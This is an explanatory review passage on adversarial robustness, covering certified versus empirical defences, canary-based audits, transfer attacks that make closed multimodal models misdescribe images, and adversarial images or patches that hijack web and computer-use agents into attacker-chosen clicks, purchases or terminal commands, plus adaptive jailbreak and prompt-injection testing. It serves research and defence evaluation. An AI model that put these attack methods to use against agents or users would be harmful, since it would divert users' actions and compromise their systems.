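Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 known counterexamples that common attacks don't find. Any verifier that declares one of these cases safe must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers.

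### Certified and empirical scores

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tested both kinds of defence on CIFAR-10 with versions of ResNet-18. The table also includes the model that led RobustBench in April 2026. The attack was PGD for the ResNet-18 networks and AutoAttack for the RobustBench model.

| Defence | Limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
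|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.9% | 25.8% | about 31% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.2% | none | 49.4% |
| RobustBench leader | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | none | 73.7% |
| Randomised smoothing, σ = 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.4% | 66.1% | about 69% |

The true robust accuracy of the CROWN-IBP network is low, but it is known to lie within a narrow range, between about 26% and 31%. The RobustBench leader has no proven minimum but is very probably more robust. Requiring proof would mean accepting a network that misclassifies nearly two thirds of ordinary images.

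CROWN-IBP dates from 2019, and progress under ℓ∞ limits has since slowed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracy for standard network designs by an average of only 0.37 percentage points.

Scores under ℓ2 limits are higher. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. On ImageNet, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% at a radius of 2, compared with 19% for Cohen's group in 2019. But these radii cover only some of the perturbations that the usual ℓ∞ limits allow. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.7 on CIFAR-10, and one within 4/255 can reach 6.1 on an ImageNet photograph.

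### Planting canaries in the training data

An average score, certified or not, can hide a group of images on which a defence is especially weak. Jung and Szyller audit defences for such weaknesses using *canaries*, training images that the auditor deliberately mislabels. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records to see how much a model reveals about them.

The auditor first trains a reference model on the original data. For each training image, m is the reference model's score for the correct label minus its score for the runner-up. The auditor then estimates how small an attack could make this margin:

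s = m − ε · Σ|∂m/∂xᵢ|

If m is 2, the slopes add up to 100 and ε is 8/255, then s is about −1.1, so an attack would probably change the label. In the main test, the auditor took the 500 images with the lowest values of s, 1% of the training set, and replaced each one's label with the runner-up. The auditor then trained the defended model as usual and checked which canaries it had learned to mislabel. Finally, the auditor used a PGD attack to try to make the model give those canaries their correct labels.

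The smallest successful perturbation found in the audit is an upper limit on a canary's distance from the decision boundary, so the canaries may be more fragile than the audit shows. The audit doesn't bound the model's overall robust accuracy, because the canaries are not typical images. For a certified defence, a single successful attack within the certified radius would refute the certificate.

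Jung and Szyller audited adversarial training and two variants of it, MART and TRADES, at 8/255:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Success of an ordinary attack | Learned canaries returned to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three defences perform similarly in a standard test but differently in the audit. With adversarial training, 61% of the learned canaries returned to their correct labels at half the budget.

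The 36.8% and 91.1% figures measure different things, although Jung and Szyller take the gap between them as evidence of failures that standard tests miss. The ordinary attack changes a model's correct answer to a wrong one. The audit's attack corrects a mistake that the auditor taught the model, which is probably easier because the image still shows the right object.

Their control test supports this reading. They matched the canaries with 500 ordinary training images of the same classes and similar values of s. The model already gave 23.8% of these images the runner-up label, and the attack corrected 99.2% of those, with smaller changes than the canaries needed. Mislabelling therefore gave the auditor more cases to test, by raising the share with the runner-up label from 23.8% to 67.4%, but didn't make the images more fragile. The audit shows that some images lie very close to the boundary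 of a supposedly robust model, but 91.1% isn't the failure rate users should expect.

The audit found no false certificates. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. With CROWN-IBP, the averages were 0.009 and 0.046, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. An average radius does not show where robustness is weak, though small radii are unsurprising for images that the auditor chose because they were near a boundary and then mislabelled.

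Testing 500 canaries took about 36 seconds, but the auditor also has to train the defended model with the canaries in its data, plus a reference model if none exists. The audit therefore tests a training method, and someone who receives only a finished model can't use it. With adversarial training, the audited network had 81.2% clean accuracy, three percentage points less than the one trained without canaries.

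## How do today's multimodal and language models stand up to hidden attacks?

The networks in those audits choose from a fixed list of labels. Multimodal models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini take an image and a question and respond in free-form text. Their developers keep the parameters secret, so an outside attacker can't compute a gradient and usually relies on transfer from other models. Since a free-form response has no single correct label, the tester also has to decide which answers count as errors.

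### Imitating another picture

A multimodal model usually begins with an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into embeddings for the language part of the model to work from. The encoders in commercial models are secret, but anyone can download others, such as CLIP. An attacker can take two pictures, say a dog and a clock tower, and alter the dog until several open encoders represent it much as they represent the clock tower. With fₘ for the m-th encoder, x for the dog and x_t for the clock tower, the attack minimises

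Σₘ [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_t))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A cosine similarity of 0.2 between the two embeddings adds 0.8 to the sum, while a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.1. If the perturbation transfers, the closed model describes a clock tower where a person sees a dog.

A perturbation computed on one encoder tends to exploit that encoder's quirks, so attackers use several. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes FRA-Attack, which normally uses three versions of CLIP. When it used only one, its average success rate on three closed models fell from about 60% to 14%.

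*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes IAU-FOA, an attack that uses five encoders and adds two main refinements. The first sorts the patches of each picture into ten groups by their embeddings and pulls each group towards its closest matches in the other picture, with less force where no good match exists. The second computes every step on five copies of the picture with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one encoder's response to light. On 100 pairs of pictures and six closed models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. Success fell to 69.2% without the first refinement and 67.5% without the second.

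In August 2026, Jia's group tried the attack on five newer commercial models, with 1,000 pairs for each:

| Model | Better of two earlier attacks | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

IAU-FOA averaged 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the stronger of the earlier attacks. Most of the improvement came on the GPT models, where the earlier attacks had done worst.

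Results from the smaller set of 100 pairs overstate how often the attacks succeed. On the six closed models, IAU-FOA succeeded 75.0% of the time over all 1,000 pairs, about 10 points less than on the 100. The 100 pairs were probably just easier, since the two earlier attacks also scored about 10 points higher on them. That makes it less likely that IAU-FOA did better there because Jia's group had chosen some of its settings on those pairs.

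### What counts as success

To score an attack, the tester has the closed model describe the altered dog image and, separately, the real clock tower image. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and Jia's group count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. Under GPT-4o's instructions, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 means a shared theme. GPT-4o must also keep the score high if one description merely contains extra information. A description that mentions both a dog and a clock tower might therefore count as a success, even though the model recognised the dog.

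Yuan's group used almost the same instructions but reported FRA-Attack's success at four thresholds:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 92.7% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 15.0% |

Across all the closed models Yuan and colleagues tested, with and without reasoning, the rate at a threshold of 0.9 was between 3.3% and 15.0%. Reasoning made little difference at any threshold. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception before reasoning begins.

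The threshold of 0.3 is too lenient, because it accepts descriptions that share only a theme. But 0.9 may be too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph could score below it. A tester could check this by having the model describe the clock tower twice and scoring the two descriptions against each other.

Jia's group report IAU-FOA's success rate only at a similarity threshold of 0.5, but Yuan's results for FRA-Attack give some idea of how it might do on a stricter test. FRA-Attack had a success rate of 67.4% and an average similarity score of 0.545 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and IAU-FOA averaged almost the same on the five newer models, at 66.7% and 0.542. FRA-Attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 45.5% at a threshold of 0.7 and 5.2% at 0.9. IAU-FOA's would probably fall steeply too, though an average over five models could hide a different spread of scores.

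To check the results without similarity scores, Yuan's group had GPT-4o pick up to three nouns from the description of the target, then looked for them in the description of the altered picture. The attack often brought something from the target into the answer, but much less often the whole scene. For the three models in the table (without reasoning), 73–92% of descriptions contained at least one of the nouns, but only 20–28% contained them all.

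The judge can also count a failed attack as a success. In Yuan's study, four older attacks scored 9–16% on the open model Gemma 3 but at most 2% on every other model. Even at the 0.9 threshold, they scored 4–10% on Gemma, while the much stronger FRA-Attack scored 9.5%. Many of these scores probably came from something other than the perturbations, perhaps vague descriptions that resemble each other. Scoring unaltered pictures would show how much to subtract.

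The two groups' results mostly agree where their tests overlap. Three earlier attacks scored 42.5%, 47.4% and 63.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Jia's tests and 42.1%, 49.2% and 62.9% in Yuan's, even though the groups used different encoders and Jia's group asked for shorter descriptions. So the numbers are fairly repeatable, but their meaning depends on the threshold. A fourth attack, AdvDiffVLM, scored 27.7% in one study and 1% in the other. The most likely reason is that Jia's group didn't hold it to the usual budget.

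### How large the perturbations are

That budget was 16/255 in both studies, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual limit for ImageNet. Yuan's group varied it on 100 pairs and averaged FRA-Attack's success over three closed models:

| Budget | Success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

People who knew what to look for would probably notice many of the perturbations at 16/255. Participants in the bird survey spotted most perturbations even at 4/255. By the brightness formula in *GreedyFool*, a change of 16 levels is visible on any untextured background that isn't almost black. If those results carry over, FRA-Attack rarely works at sizes that people usually miss.

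Some pixels change by less than the full amount. Jia's group measured image quality on only three examples, not the full set, and their figures correspond to a typical change of about 7 levels. The average SSIM was 0.77, where 1 means identical.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls perturbations of this kind imperceptible. Its examples show several attacks at 16/255 with comparable visual quality, and two others that leave obvious artefacts. But attacks that look equally good can all be visible. Visible noise doesn't make the pictures invalid, since a dog with faint noise is still plainly a dog, and someone who sees only the altered copy might take the noise for poor compression.

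Simple image processing can remove some of the effect. A very light blur reduced FRA-Attack's average success on the same three models from 60% to 18%, while JPEG compression and slight cropping didn't reduce it at all. IAU-FOA was harder to remove, and still had 58.7% success on the easier 100 pairs after the most effective of six cleaning methods, a neural network called DISCO. Neither attack was adapted to these defenses, so an attack designed to survive a blur might lose much less of its success.

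### Agents that act on screenshots

A wrong description may do little harm, but some multimodal models also act on what they see. A *web agent* takes a screenshot of a page, chooses the next click and repeats this until it finishes the user's task. Much of a typical page comes from third parties, such as advertisers and sellers. The user may never look at the page, and then the perturbation doesn't need to be hidden from a person.

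*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker control only a square about 300 pixels wide, such as an advert on an otherwise trusted page. The attack first uses a diffusion model to partly redraw the advert, steering each step towards a picture that makes the agent choose the attacker's action. It then adjusts the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice a change. The limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel applies only to this second stage, so the redrawing can change pixels by more.

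MIRAGE attacks SeeAct, an agent that states its next action in words and then selects the matching button. On 163 tasks, the attack changed both the stated action and the button to the attacker's choice 70–97% of the time, depending on which of four open models ran the agent. Dai's group had full access to those models and took about an hour to compute each adversarial image.

They also tested how noticeable the attack was. Thirty people each saw ten pairs of screenshots, one with MIRAGE and one with an earlier attack, and chose the one that looked malicious:

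| Earlier attack in the pair | Chose the earlier attack | Chose MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Attack | 54 | 6 |
| Context Ignoring | 59 | 1 |
| Pop-up | 52 | 8 |
| EIA | 58 | 2 |
| WebInject | 55 | 5 |

The paper's text gives the total number of choices against MIRAGE as 8, but that counts only the pop-up comparison. The total across the table is 22 of 300, or about 7%.

Even the correct total doesn't show that people overlooked MIRAGE, because they had to choose one screenshot from each pair and the alternatives were crude. Two of the earlier attacks put readable instructions in the advert's place, and another showed a pop-up. A viewer who found MIRAGE's advert suspicious every time, but the pop-up even more so, would always choose the pop-up, and MIRAGE would get a perfect score.

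The study therefore shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than these five attacks, on the two pairs of screenshots used for each. To learn whether people find MIRAGE's pages suspicious, the researchers would have to mix them with untouched pages and ask about each page separately, as *SCOOTER* did for photographs.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the browser clicks the attacker's item. The paper's attack, WebMirage, alters one picture on the page, such as a product photograph, with a budget of 16/255. The attacker can't know where the picture will appear or what will surround it, so the attack averages its loss over many rearranged versions of the page.

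An agent's software usually extracts a short command from the model's longer answer and discards the rest. For WebMirage, Han's group also traced which parts of the answer reach the browser and optimised only those, about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 88. This raised average success from 70.4% to 91.9%. The best earlier attack reached 17.4% on the same 2,250 tasks, which covered 13 public websites and a test shop. On the public sites, the group swapped in the altered picture only in their own browser.

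In these tasks, the attacker's item competed with others that also suited the request. When the item was visible but irrelevant to the request, agents chose it only 2–3% of the time. WebMirage is therefore better at diverting a sale from a competitor than at making an agent buy something unrelated. With SeeAct, most of the wrong choices also led to a completed purchase or booking, since the attack's success rate fell only from 90.0% at the click to 86.9% at the end of the task.

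An attacker with full access to the model can succeed with a smaller perturbation. At 8/255, WebMirage still succeeded on 73.2% of shopping tasks, while FRA-Attack, which had to transfer to closed models, succeeded 28.3% of the time on a quite different task. When WebMirage's perturbations were computed on one model and used on another, they worked 81–94% of the time if the models were closely related, but only 4.5–23.8% of the time if they came from different families. The 91.9% success rate is realistic for someone who runs an agent on a known open model, but not for a user of a closed one.

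Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, studied agents that operate a whole computer. They trained a patch of 700 by 500 pixels to make an agent run an unwanted terminal command, then counted how many of 600 attempts got through each stage:

- In 84.5%, the model produced the text that the attacker wanted.
- In 47.0%, the agent's software recognised the text as the intended action.
- In 20.3%, the command had its intended effect on the computer.

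Measuring only the model's output would have given a success rate four times as high as the share of attempts that did damage. Even the 20.3% comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The patch was in the same position as in training, the attacker had full access to the model, and the user's harmless task already required a terminal. All the tests ran in isolated environments on pages that Liu's group controlled.

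The patch's budget was about 32/255, which Yuan and colleagues describe as well beyond what usually counts as imperceptible. A person looking at the page would probably see the noise but might not suspect an attack. In some successful cases, the agent ran the command and then continued the original task, so a user who checked only the result might find nothing wrong.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of defences

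Han's group also tested defences against WebMirage. Three existing ones, which look for injected text, inconsistent image captions or risky actions, left the attack's success rate at 86.5% or higher. Another defence gave every item on the page a new random code at each step, so that the attacker couldn't prepare for a particular code. On shopping tasks, this cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 15.9%. The perturbations in that test were fixed, so it is unclear how well an attack designed for random codes would have done.

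The same doubt applies to many defences for text. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction placed in material that the model reads, such as a web page, sometimes in the invisible characters described earlier. Developers of defences have often tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks, which is like testing an image classifier with perturbations computed for a different one.

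Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. They searched for successful attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The automatic methods work in much the same way, repeatedly proposing texts, scoring the system's responses and revising the most promising texts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

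As with images, a model's score against one attack is only an upper limit on its robustness. When the test is a collection of old prompts, the model's actual robustness may be far lower, because a filter that has learned to recognise those prompts will do well on them whether or not it can recognise new ones.

A success rate above 90% means that the search eventually found a working text for that share of the attacker's goals, perhaps after a great many attempts, not that nine prompts in ten work. A person might still notice the text, because searches of this kind don't generally require it to look ordinary. Visibility hardly matters for a jailbreak, since the attacker writes the prompt and nobody else has to read it. But when the text is injected into a shared document, someone who notices it could remove it before the model reads it.

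Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness is harder to measure in language models than it was in image classifiers. In an image test with an ℓp budget, a program can check both the size of the perturbation and the label. A jailbreak has no comparable limit on its wording, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, attacks are also harder to find, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that a defence is sound.

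In tests of multimodal models, the perturbation has an exact budget, but the answer is free text, so the result depends on a judge and a threshold. Developers can also change or withdraw closed models at any time. Once that happens to the five models that Jia's group tested, nobody will be able to check the 66.7% result by repeating the experiment.
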